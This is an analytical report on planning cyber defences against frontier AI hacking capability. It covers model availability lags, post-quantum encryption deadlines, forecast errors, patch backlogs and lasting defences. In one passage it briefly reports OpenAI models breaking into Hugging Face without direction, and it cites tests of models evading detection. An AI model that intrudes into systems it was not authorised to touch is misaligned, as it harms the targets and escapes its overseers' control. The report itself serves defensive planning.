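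The example treats the redesign as useless until it is complete, but a real project would probably provide some protection earlier. If the most valuable part took six months, it would be ready in June 2027, only two to five months late. The example also assumes that open models will catch up with Astra as quickly as they caught up with earlier models, and that attackers will use the new skill at once. If a state had the skill from September 2026, the exposure to that state would last 21 months.

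The redesign also has to withstand models newer than Astra. By June 2028, the best open models should match closed ones released between November 2027 and February 2028. If engineers planned only for Astra, attackers would have models more than a year ahead of it. Engineers should plan for the frontier as of S + L − A at the earliest, and for a later one if the network has to last several years.

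### Short and long lead times

Premise 5 is false for many useful measures. Organisations can often upgrade TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, by changing a server's settings. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that this often reduces risk immediately, without a major redesign. AISI completed the first phase of rebuilding its test environments in about nine weeks. Both the TLS upgrade and this first phase fit within a four-month lag.

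Even a short project can finish late if the defender is slow to learn of the threat. If R is the time between a model's release and a defender's decision to act, L is the project's lead time and A is the lag, the defence is in time only if R + L ≤ A. AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after Astra's release, when one to four months of the lag remained. Defenders who followed OpenAI's announcements had longer, because the company had already said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level.

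Other measures take far longer than the lag. Britain's Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an older NSA estimate that new cryptography can take "20 years or more" to reach every national security system. Premise 5 is true if even one such measure is essential. Defenders therefore need long-range forecasts for some projects, while for others they can wait for a model's release and then act quickly.

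### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers had a similar planning problem long before frontier AI. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time, but a large quantum computer could. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is already late. It is late if

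x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption. The organisation keeps using the old encryption for those y years, and data it encrypts on the last day must stay secret for another x years. If attackers can break the old encryption before then, they can read the data while it is still sensitive.

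Attackers can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains this tactic, known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Mosca's y corresponds to the lead time L, and z to the time from now until T + A. Adding x gives a stricter starting rule:

S ≤ T + A − L − x

For a break-in to a live network, x is zero, because an attacker cannot use a model from 2028 to break into the network as it was in 2026. For medical records that must stay private for 20 years, the latest starting date is 20 years earlier.

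Suppose an organisation finishes changing its encryption in January 2031, about four years from now, and its data must stay secret for ten years. The data is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2041. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Nobody had publicly broken it by early December 2026, which is consistent with his first estimate but is little evidence about whether someone will break it before 2041.

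### Timetables for post-quantum encryption

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The British timetable has three stages, ending in 2028, 2031 and 2035 (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The American dates in the table come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) and ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

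| Who | What must be done | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK organisations | Find where they use encryption and make a plan | 2028 |
| UK organisations | Complete the highest-priority changes | 1 January 2031 |
| UK organisations | Complete the whole change | 2035 |
| US national security systems | Buy only commercial systems that support the new encryption | From 2027 |
| US national security systems | Phase out older systems that cannot run it | 2030 |
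| US federal agencies | Protect key exchange on the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Protect digital signatures on the most important systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Complete the whole change | 2035 |

In key exchange, two computers agree on a secret key. Digital signatures show who issued a message or a piece of software.

These deadlines do not show how long the work takes. If the NSA's older estimate of 20 years were right and work had begun in 2026, the last systems would change in 2046. But some parts go much faster. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told reporters that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. A few browser makers and cloud companies can protect a lot of traffic by updating their own software, but that does little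 for an old industrial controller whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates.

### The NSA's warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin report that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that make some current encryption less secure. The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat, and said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

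The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites and software, and left its recommended post-quantum standards unchanged. It did not claim that anyone had broken the encryption in common use. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin found no claim in the guidance that the methods to be removed had become weaker, and none of them is currently approved for US national security systems anyway.

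On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement included no timelines. The NSA signed both messages, and they are compatible because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, nevertheless presented them as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

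Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The NSA did not say whether its warning referred to this work. Sabin reports that earlier viral rumours about AI and encryption were overblown, so an unexplained warning is weak evidence that a break is near.

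The NCSC responded by asking organisations to keep to its existing timetable, with a "measured approach" for most users. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, moved the company's deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", and aimed to finish most critical systems by the end of March. Google had already brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029. Cloudflare and Google can update much of their infrastructure themselves, so most organisations probably could not match their dates.

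Anthropic's result also shows that a replacement can lose some of its safety margin before everyone has installed it. Organisations can prepare for this with cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly. In *Cryptographic agility*, the NCSC (2026) recommended including it in the move to post-quantum encryption. Agility adds some work now, but it shortens the lead time L if another change is needed.

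### How accurate earlier forecasts were

All these starting dates depend on a forecast of T, so a planner needs to know how wrong such forecasts have been. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. That attack may not count as advanced, but it makes the forecast look too slow.

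The NCSC uses the British government's scale of probability terms, on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent. Events with that probability happen often, so one attack does not show that the judgement was bad. A hospital that read "unlikely" as "we can ignore this until 2027" would have made the larger mistake. The NCSC also correctly expected the most important development to be AI that helps find and exploit flaws.

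AISI also underestimated how soon a model would succeed on Zero Energy. It had not expected any model released in 2026 to get through the network, but Astra did so about four months before the end of the year. The forecast may have been off by more than four months, because AISI did not say when in 2027 or later it expected a success.

Expert panels have made similar mistakes about benchmarks. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of the problems in June 2022 and about half by June 2025, but the best model solved half in June 2022. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI would perform at gold-medal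 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 two companies announced that their AI systems had performed at that level.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Steinhardt's forecasters also expected image classifiers to reach about 70 per cent accuracy on pictures altered to fool them, but the actual result was about 67. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still training and hiring them a decade later. His forecast was about a whole job, with its legal and practical obstacles, not just a test score. A planner should expect a similar gap between a model passing a hacking test and criminals using it routinely.

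### How large a margin the errors justify

Forecast errors measured in months are hard to compare, because a forecast for next year has less room to be wrong than one for the next decade. A better measure is the actual wait divided by the expected wait.

The first two rows below start from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon in September 2025. They show how long it should have taken to reach a two-hour horizon at the rates of progress in AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates. AISI did not publish either result as a prediction. The best models had reached about two hours by April 2026.

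| Expectation | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour horizon, November 2025 rate | 23 months | 7 months | 0.30 |
| Two-hour horizon, February 2026 rate | 14 months | 7 months | 0.51 |
| Half of the MATH problems, 2021 panel | 46 months | 10 months | 0.22 |

Halving the expected wait would have been just enough in the second case and too little in the other two. If a planner expects a capability in F months and multiplies that by a ratio r, the margin is

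M = (1 − r) × F

and the starting rule becomes

S ≤ T + A − L − M

If r is 0.5, a 24-month forecast needs a 12-month margin. A fixed margin, such as three months, would be too small for distant dates and might be too large for near ones.

These cases do not prove that one-half is the right ratio. There are only three, two of them concern the same event, and all are forecasts that turned out too slow. Forecasters have also learned from some of these mistakes, so halving the wait in a new forecast that already uses a faster rate may overcorrect. Half the expected wait is a reasonable starting point when finishing a defence late would do serious harm. A smaller margin is often enough for less important projects.

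### Official warnings as planning assumptions

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States predicted that frontier models would exceed current industry expectations, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no probability and did not define the capability they expected, so nobody can calculate T from their statement. But it supports reviewing risk assumptions every few months instead of once a year. They also asked leaders to assume that breaches will occur and to plan for fast containment and recovery.

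The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published on 4 November, warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses exposed. The agency had called such attacks "highly likely", which means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent on the government's scale.

An infrastructure operator should not treat November 2028 as the expected date of the first attack. Suppose the chance of at least one attack within 24 months is 85 per cent. If the risk were the same every month, the chance would reach 50 per cent after about nine months. If the monthly risk rose steadily from zero, it would reach 50 per cent after 14 to 15 months. In both cases, an 18-month project begun on the day of the warning would finish after the chance of an attack had passed 50 per cent.

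This calculation covers an attack anywhere in Britain, and the risk to any one operator is much lower. A particular water company therefore can't use the NCSC's warning to work out when to expect an attack. The warning is better evidence for the government, which has to prepare for the first successful attack wherever it happens.

### Planning with three scenarios

Organisations can act without agreeing on one forecast. Suppose a defender worries about a model that can complete hacking tasks 16 times as long as those GPT-6 Astra can manage, which would take four doublings of the time horizon. The slow scenario uses AISI's older estimate of the doubling time, and the central scenario uses its newer one. The fast scenario uses three months, which is close to what AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest.

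| Scenario | Doubling time | Lag | Attackers have the capability | Latest start for an 18-month project | If work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 months | 7 months | December 2029 | June 2028 | 18 months early |
| Central | 4.7 months | 5 months | September 2028 | March 2027 | 3 months early |
| Fast | 3 months | 4 months | January 2028 | July 2026 | 5 months late |

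These dates illustrate the method and do not predict a particular attack. The fast scenario already allows for faster progress than the central one, so subtracting the full margin M from its date would count the same error twice. If the lag is zero, as it is for state attackers, the project would be two months late in the central scenario and nine months late in the fast one.

Some work is worth doing whichever scenario proves right. The Five Eyes agencies recommended five actions that they admitted were not new, such as faster patching and stronger control of access to important systems. Attackers already exploit the weaknesses these actions address, so the actions help even if AI progress stops. An organisation can also inventory its systems, get prices from suppliers and agree in advance who may approve the next stage. If this preparation takes six months off an 18-month project, the latest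 start date becomes six months later in every scenario.

Buying equipment that can run post-quantum encryption is also cheap during routine replacement. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action* reports that G7 officials recommend adding this protection when organisations renew their technology anyway. A device bought in 2026 that lasts ten years will still be in use in 2036, after the last British deadline. If it can't run the new encryption, its owner will have to replace it early or accept the risk.

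### The cost of acting too early or too late

A defence that is ready too early costs money to run, and its equipment ages before anyone needs it. The organisation may also choose a technology that later proves weak. A late defence leaves the organisation open to attack until it is ready.

Let c_e be the cost of each month the defence is early and c_l the expected loss in each month it is late. Let p be the chance that attackers already have the capability on the planned completion date. Finishing one month sooner saves c_l with probability p and wastes c_e with probability 1 − p. The two balance when

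p = c_e / (c_e + c_l)

Suppose a hospital loses £10,000 for each month it is early and expects to lose £90,000 for each month it is late. Then p is 10 per cent, so the hospital should finish by the date on which attackers have a 10 per cent chance of having the capability, which is earlier than the most likely date.

The three scenarios can supply that date. If the slow one has a 25 per cent chance, the central one 50 and the fast one 25, the probability first passes 10 per cent in January 2028. The hospital should have begun in July 2026, so it should start now. For a small firm that loses £8,000 a month by being early and £2,000 by being late, p is 80 per cent. The probability does not pass that level until December 2029, so the firm can wait until June 2028. The two organisations can accept the same forecast and rightly choose start dates almost two years apart.

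The formula assumes that losses rise evenly from month to month, which is not always true. If an attacker copies a hospital's records, restoring its systems won't make the records secret again. In such cases, a single month of exposure may do most of the damage, which is a reason to aim for an earlier date than the formula gives. Starting too early is easier to correct if the project has stages, because managers can stop after the first one.

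### Triggers that bring work forward

A trigger is an event that an organisation agrees in advance to act on. Without one, managers may argue over every new model until the lag has passed. Each trigger needs an event that anyone can check, a person responsible for acting on it and a deadline. The organisation in the 18-month example might use these:

| Observable event | Owner | Action and deadline |
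|---|---|---|
| A released model scores above 75 per cent in Irregular's tests of avoiding detection (GPT-6 Astra scored 52) | Chief information security officer | Ask the board to fund the next stage within 30 days |
| An open-weight model gets through Zero Energy | Head of network security | Isolate the most exposed old systems within 14 days |
| A new measurement puts the availability lag below four months | Risk manager | Recalculate all starting dates within 30 days |
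| The NCSC stops recommending an encryption method the organisation uses | Head of cryptography | Present a replacement plan within 60 days |
| AI spending, chip sales and data centre construction all slow for three quarters | Risk manager | Advise the board within 60 days on postponing later stages |
| Six months pass without any other trigger | Board | Review every date at its next meeting |

The thresholds and deadlines are illustrative, and each organisation would have to choose its own. But a trigger event has to come early enough for the action to finish in time. If an organisation waited until a released model beat a network with active defenders before starting an 18-month project, it would finish 11 to 14 months after attackers could do the same. The first trigger therefore uses a weaker sign that models are approaching that ability. If that sign proved to be a false alarm, the organisation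 would lose only the cost of one stage.

A trigger also needs funding. If the security chief has to request a new budget after the event, the time to get approval adds to R and uses up part of the lag. A board can avoid this delay by approving a limited sum in advance, to be released as soon as the event occurs.

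## Which defences keep their value as attackers improve

Money that a board approves in advance is well spent only if the defences it buys will still work when the project ends. Defences that work mainly because an attack takes skill or time lose value when a model supplies both. Those that remove something every attacker needs, such as a connection to the target, keep more of their value.

### Defences that weaken

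Patching protects an organisation only if it installs a fix before attackers can use the flaw. If attackers need e days after a fix appears to build an exploit, and the organisation needs p days to install the fix, the exploit works for p − e days, or not at all if e is larger than p. In Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a flaw from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days, according to CyberScoop. If attackers went from needing 30 days to needing one, an organisation that always took 43 days to patch would be exposed for 42 days instead of 13.

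A published fix can speed up attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits this way. The analyst firm Gartner warned in May 2026 that the time between patch and exploit had collapsed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

Obscurity means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. It helps when an expert would need weeks to study a system, but much less when a model can do the reading. Steelwise, a small consultancy, reports that NHS England told staff to make nearly all its public source code private by 11 May 2026 because of what AI could now find in it. Making the code private does not remove its flaws, and people may already have copies. It could still delay attackers, which would help if the NHS used the time to repair the code, but it also stops outsiders who used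 to report flaws from looking for them.

Much security software detects attacks by comparing files and commands with those from earlier attacks. This catches criminals who reuse a tool, but an agent that writes a new tool for each target leaves no familiar file. The Astra models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. Watching for unusual behaviour should last longer, because intruders who want a database have to copy it, whatever tool they use. A patient intruder can make the copying look like ordinary work, so this detection may weaken too.

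### Defences that last longer

If a service is unreachable from the internet, an outside attacker cannot exploit its flaws, however many it has, without first getting inside the network by another route.

Isolation limits how far an intruder can spread. If an intruder on one of 1,000 machines can reach all the others, a single flaw puts all 1,000 at risk. If the owner divides them into 20 separate groups of 50, the same flaw puts 50 at risk, and the intruder needs another way into each further group. Least privilege limits accounts in a similar way by giving each one only the permissions its user needs, so a receptionist's stolen login does not open the payroll system. A skilled attacker may get past these limits, but only after finding a flaw in the software that enforces them.

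Passkeys protect against phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving away a login. A passkey is a secret key that the user never types. At sign-in, the user's device uses it to sign a random message, but only for the genuine website's address, so even a perfect copy of the site at another address gets nothing it can use. One-time codes are weaker because a fake site can ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. Models that write more convincing messages will make more people click, but they won't change what the device signs. The attacker can still try to persuade a help desk to reset the account.

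Backups let an organisation restore its data no matter how an attacker destroyed it. An intruder who controls the administrator accounts can delete any backup those accounts can reach, so at least one copy has to be inaccessible from them. Staff also need to practise restoring data from that copy, or they may discover during an attack that it does not work. Backups do not stop a criminal from publishing stolen secrets.

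Taking services off the internet is a lasting defence, but doing it with a virtual private network (VPN) makes it depend on fast patching. A company can put 40 services behind a VPN, which staff must sign in to first, but the VPN gateway itself faces the internet and can have flaws. According to Security Point Break (2026), researchers repeatedly linked ransomware in 2025 to VPN flaws, among other causes. The change is still usually an improvement, because one gateway is easier to maintain than 40 services. The company can reduce its dependence on fast patching by letting each user reach only a few services after signing in, instead of the whole network.

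### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

Peter Haigh's advice appeared on 1 December in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The steps in the table come from accounts in Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine. The times are rough estimates for a medium-sized organisation and do not come from the NCSC.

| Step | What it blocks | Rough time | Who will struggle |
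|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary internet access and put other systems behind an identity system or VPN | Direct attacks from outside | Days for a forgotten service, months for one that suppliers use | Online shops and others that must serve the public |
| Fix flaws within hours | Exploits for newly published flaws | Months to prepare, then hours for each fix | Hospitals and factories that cannot stop machines at will |
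| Monitor continuously and respond quickly | Intruders who have already got in | Weeks with an outside service, up to a year for an in-house team | Small firms with nobody on duty at night |
| Prepare to isolate and recover systems while critical services keep running | The spread of an attack and a long shutdown | Weeks for a plan, a year or more to divide a large network | Organisations that run everything on one network |
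| Replace internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, or take them offline | Attacks on flaws that will never get a fix | Hours to disconnect, years to replace | Operators of old industrial equipment |
| Use passkeys, or multi-factor login elsewhere, and protect administrator accounts | Phishing and stolen passwords | Weeks to months | Users of old software that accepts only passwords |
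| Keep tested backups and rehearse incident response | Permanent loss of data and slow recovery | Weeks, then regular practice | Organisations without spare machines for a full test |
| Review risk assessments from 2025 or earlier | Decisions that assume weaker attackers | Days to weeks | Firms that never recorded which risks they accepted |

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wanted technical teams to address internet-connected systems first, then legacy systems, then everything else. The owner of each system that stays online should know it exists, maintain it fast enough, and be able to detect suspicious activity, isolate the system and recover it. KBY suggests recording a named owner for each system and marking those the team cannot patch within a day.

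Some legacy systems will fail all these tests and still be impossible to switch off. Haigh advised assuming that an attacker may already be inside them. In practice, the owner can cut every connection such a system does not need and monitor the few that remain. Such systems are common in the energy sector, where ITPro reports that many old systems were never meant to be connected to the internet.

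A review of old risk assessments should begin with risks the organisation accepted because an attack looked too difficult. Suppose a company left an internal server unpatched in 2024 because it judged that breaking in would take an expert several weeks. If a model can do that work for a few hundred dollars, that reason no longer holds. The decision may still be sound if the company accepted the risk because the server held nothing of value and connected to nothing else.

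### Where New Zealand is more specific

*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), published in April by New Zealand's NCSC, told network defenders to divide networks into segments, uninstall unused applications and disable unused services and accounts. These are good first jobs for a small team because most need no new equipment. The paper also gave senior leaders questions to ask their staff, including how the organisation would manage if it had to patch more often and what its last practice exercise had shown.

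In June, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommended a software bill of materials for outside software, which lists the components inside a product. When someone finds a flaw in a shared component, the organisation can search the list instead of asking every supplier. The agency thought it likely that people would use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. But an organisation that installs every new version immediately may also install malware, since malware such as Shai-Hulud has compromised major open-source packages.

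NCSC New Zealand also explained how organisations can safely scan their own code with AI. The tool should work in a sandbox, ideally in a test environment, through an account with only the permissions it needs. If it runs as an online service, it may send source code or other confidential material to the vendor. Before starting, an organisation needs a way to filter out false alarms and decide which findings to fix first. The agency advised fixing root causes and whole classes of flaw, which prevents the same mistake from recurring in another file.

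### The patch queue

Fixing flaws within hours is probably the hardest of Haigh's steps, because the number of fixes is rising. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC expects a "forced correction" of technical debt, according to Computer Weekly. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, Whitehouse (2026) describes technical debt as the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations prefer short-term gains to building resilient products. He told organisations to prepare for the wave of patches that this correction would bring.

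A queue shows why a wave is hard to absorb. Let a be the number of fixes that arrive each month, s the number the team can apply, and B₀ the backlog at the start. If a is larger than s, the backlog after m months is

B = B₀ + (a − s) × m

Suppose 250 fixes arrive each month and a team applies 100. Its backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 1,800 after a year. If the team applies fixes in the order they arrive, a fix that arrives at that point will wait 18 months.

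The backlog would also last long after the surge ended. If arrivals fell to 80 a month after the first six months, the team would have 900 fixes waiting and could reduce the backlog by only 20 a month, so it would need another 45 months to catch up.

Real queues were growing before the strongest models arrived. In Verizon's study, the median of 43 days was up from 32 the year before, and the share of known exploited flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38 to 26 per cent. Security Point Break adds that the number of flaws on the organisations' systems, counted once for each place they occur, rose 78 per cent, from 296 million to 527 million, while the number fixed proactively rose only about 30 per cent. According to CPO Magazine, the data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so the models of 2026 did not cause the slowdown.

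### Automating, prioritising and retiring

An organisation can apply more fixes, prioritise them better, or own fewer systems that need them. The table continues the illustration with a team that can apply 100 fixes a month by hand and starts with no backlog.

| Response | Fixes arriving each month | Left for the team | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 | 1,800 |
| Retire systems that need a fifth of the fixes | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |
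| Install half the fixes automatically | 250 | 125 | 300 |
| Do both | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Automation helps most in this example and is also the fastest way to install a single fix. The NCSC recommended switching on automatic updates, including on embedded devices, and using "hot" patches that need no restart, provided they do not disrupt services. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* quotes Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust, who said many companies scan for flaws only once a month, and some only once a quarter. A company that scans monthly learns about a new flaw 15 days late on average, so it cannot fix flaws within hours however fast it installs updates.

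Automatic patching can spread a bad update as fast as a good one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That update was for detection software and did not patch a flaw, but an automatic patch can fail in the same way. A common precaution is to install an update on a few machines first and wait some hours before sending it to the rest.

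How long a company should test a security patch before installing it depends on how quickly attackers move. Suppose five days of testing lower the chance of an outage from 2 to 0.5 per cent, and an outage costs £100,000. Testing then saves £1,500 on average. If a break-in would cost £5 million and each day of delay adds a one in 50,000 chance of a break-in, waiting five days costs £500 on average and is worthwhile. If faster attackers raise that chance to one in 10,000 a day, waiting costs £2,500 and the company should test for less time. A hospital would need a different calculation, because an outage there can harm patients.

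Prioritisation gets the dangerous flaws fixed first, though it does not reduce the number of fixes. On 10 June, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and whether it gives them control of the system. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, compared with an earlier average of two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). If a flaw meets all four, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in, as CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports.

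At one large agency, CISA found that only 1 per cent of flaws needed a fix within three days, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. If the same shares applied to the 250 fixes in the illustration, two or three a month would be urgent and 150 could wait for an upgrade that installs them together. That would leave the team with the 100 it can handle. But a flaw can move up the ranking overnight if a model makes it easy to exploit, so staff have to repeat the ranking often.

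Even a three-day deadline may be too ambitious. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage it. CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the longer deadline. The NCSC's "within hours" is stricter than the deadline the US government sets for its own departments. Most organisations can realistically meet it only for a short list of internet-facing systems, which is another reason to keep that list short.

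Retiring a system permanently removes the need to fix its flaws, including those nobody has found yet. It takes the longest because someone has to replace what the system did. Vendors can also reduce the number of fixes needed. Whitehouse asked them to use memory safety and containment, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. A memory-safe programming language prevents a whole class of common errors, and containment limits what an attacker can do with the errors that remain.

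### What defenders have gained from AI

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders can use frontier models to harden systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. Most published figures are about finding and fixing flaws. They are easy to misread, because a model's report of a flaw may be wrong or a duplicate, and a confirmed flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it.

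Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that it had about 50 partners within a month. By then they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 findings. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic rated 6,202 of these high or critical. Outside security firms checked a large subset of the serious findings and confirmed 90.6 per cent of those they checked.

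Far fewer fixes are visible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes Patrick Garrity's analysis of Anthropic's public records of 2 November. Garrity works at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data.

| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public records, November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,276 | 217 |
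| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Two British government pilots | Over 1,000 | – | Over 1,000 |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | – | – | 2,100 |

The 217 fixes are about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's findings and 4 per cent of those confirmed as real and unique. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in September. Over about two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. But these records do not include every repair, since Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws with Mythos Preview.

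Human review is a bottleneck both for Anthropic and for the maintainers who receive its reports. By 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Other maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, asked it to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. He found that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of its reviewed findings are genuine. The results from curl alone can't disprove that figure, but they show that the rate can be much lower for a particular piece of software.

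VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have mattered little, or defenders may have found them first, which was the programme's purpose. The figure cannot show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, began in May 2026. It used GPT-5.5 and the Codex Security tool to help developers find flaws, check fixes and build protection into software. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit 948 Linux flaws. Exploiting a flaw is stronger proof that it exists than describing it in a report, but the figure does not measure how many were repaired.

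The British pilots tested government systems, and ITPro reports that the flaws were found and fixed. Government staff repaired systems they ran themselves, so they did not depend on overworked volunteers. Mozilla had the same advantage. Early access seems to help most when one organisation can find a flaw, repair it and deliver the update.

### Does growing capability favour attack or defence?

The best case for defence comes from Mozilla, which found 22 flaws in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's Bobby Holley concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. A program has a finite number of flaws, the developer can search for them before release, and one repair can protect every user. Richard Horne of the NCSC also thought such tools could be a net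 positive for security, provided people secured them properly.

Those who expect attackers to gain more point out that a defender has to fix every serious flaw and persuade millions of people to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate reported that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. This was easier than finding them the first time because the researchers knew what to look for, but an attacker can learn the same thing by reading a published fix.

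In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, growing investment helped the attacker while both sides invested little, and the defender once both invested a lot.

A simplified version of the software model shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and a user installs a share f of the repairs. An attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and it is still open on the user's machine. The chance that at least one such flaw exists is

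P = 1 − [1 − q(1 − fq)]^N

The table shows P for a program with ten flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | User installs every fix | User installs 90% of fixes | User installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | Over 99% |

When attackers and defenders both find few flaws, better tools help the attacker, because the defender will probably have missed whatever the attacker finds. When both find nearly all of them, the defender has usually already fixed the flaw the attacker finds. As tools improve, risk therefore rises and then falls for a user who installs every fix. It falls much less for a user who misses one fix in ten, and not at all for a legacy system that gets no fixes.

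Holley and his critics may therefore both be right. Better models could eventually make a well-maintained browser very hard to attack, but they can make it easier to attack during the transition. Nobody knows how long the transition will last or how many flaws today's software still contains. A sign of progress would be each new model finding fewer flaws in the same old code. Mozilla's jump from 22 to 271 flaws suggests that Firefox had not reached that point in spring 2026.

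Early access can shorten the transition. If the defender finds 90 per cent of the flaws while the attacker still finds only 50 per cent, and the user installs every fix, the attacker's chance of success falls from 94 to 40 per cent. If the user installs 90 per cent of the fixes, it falls from 96 to 63 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore depends on users installing the fixes, which programmes such as Glasswing do not control.

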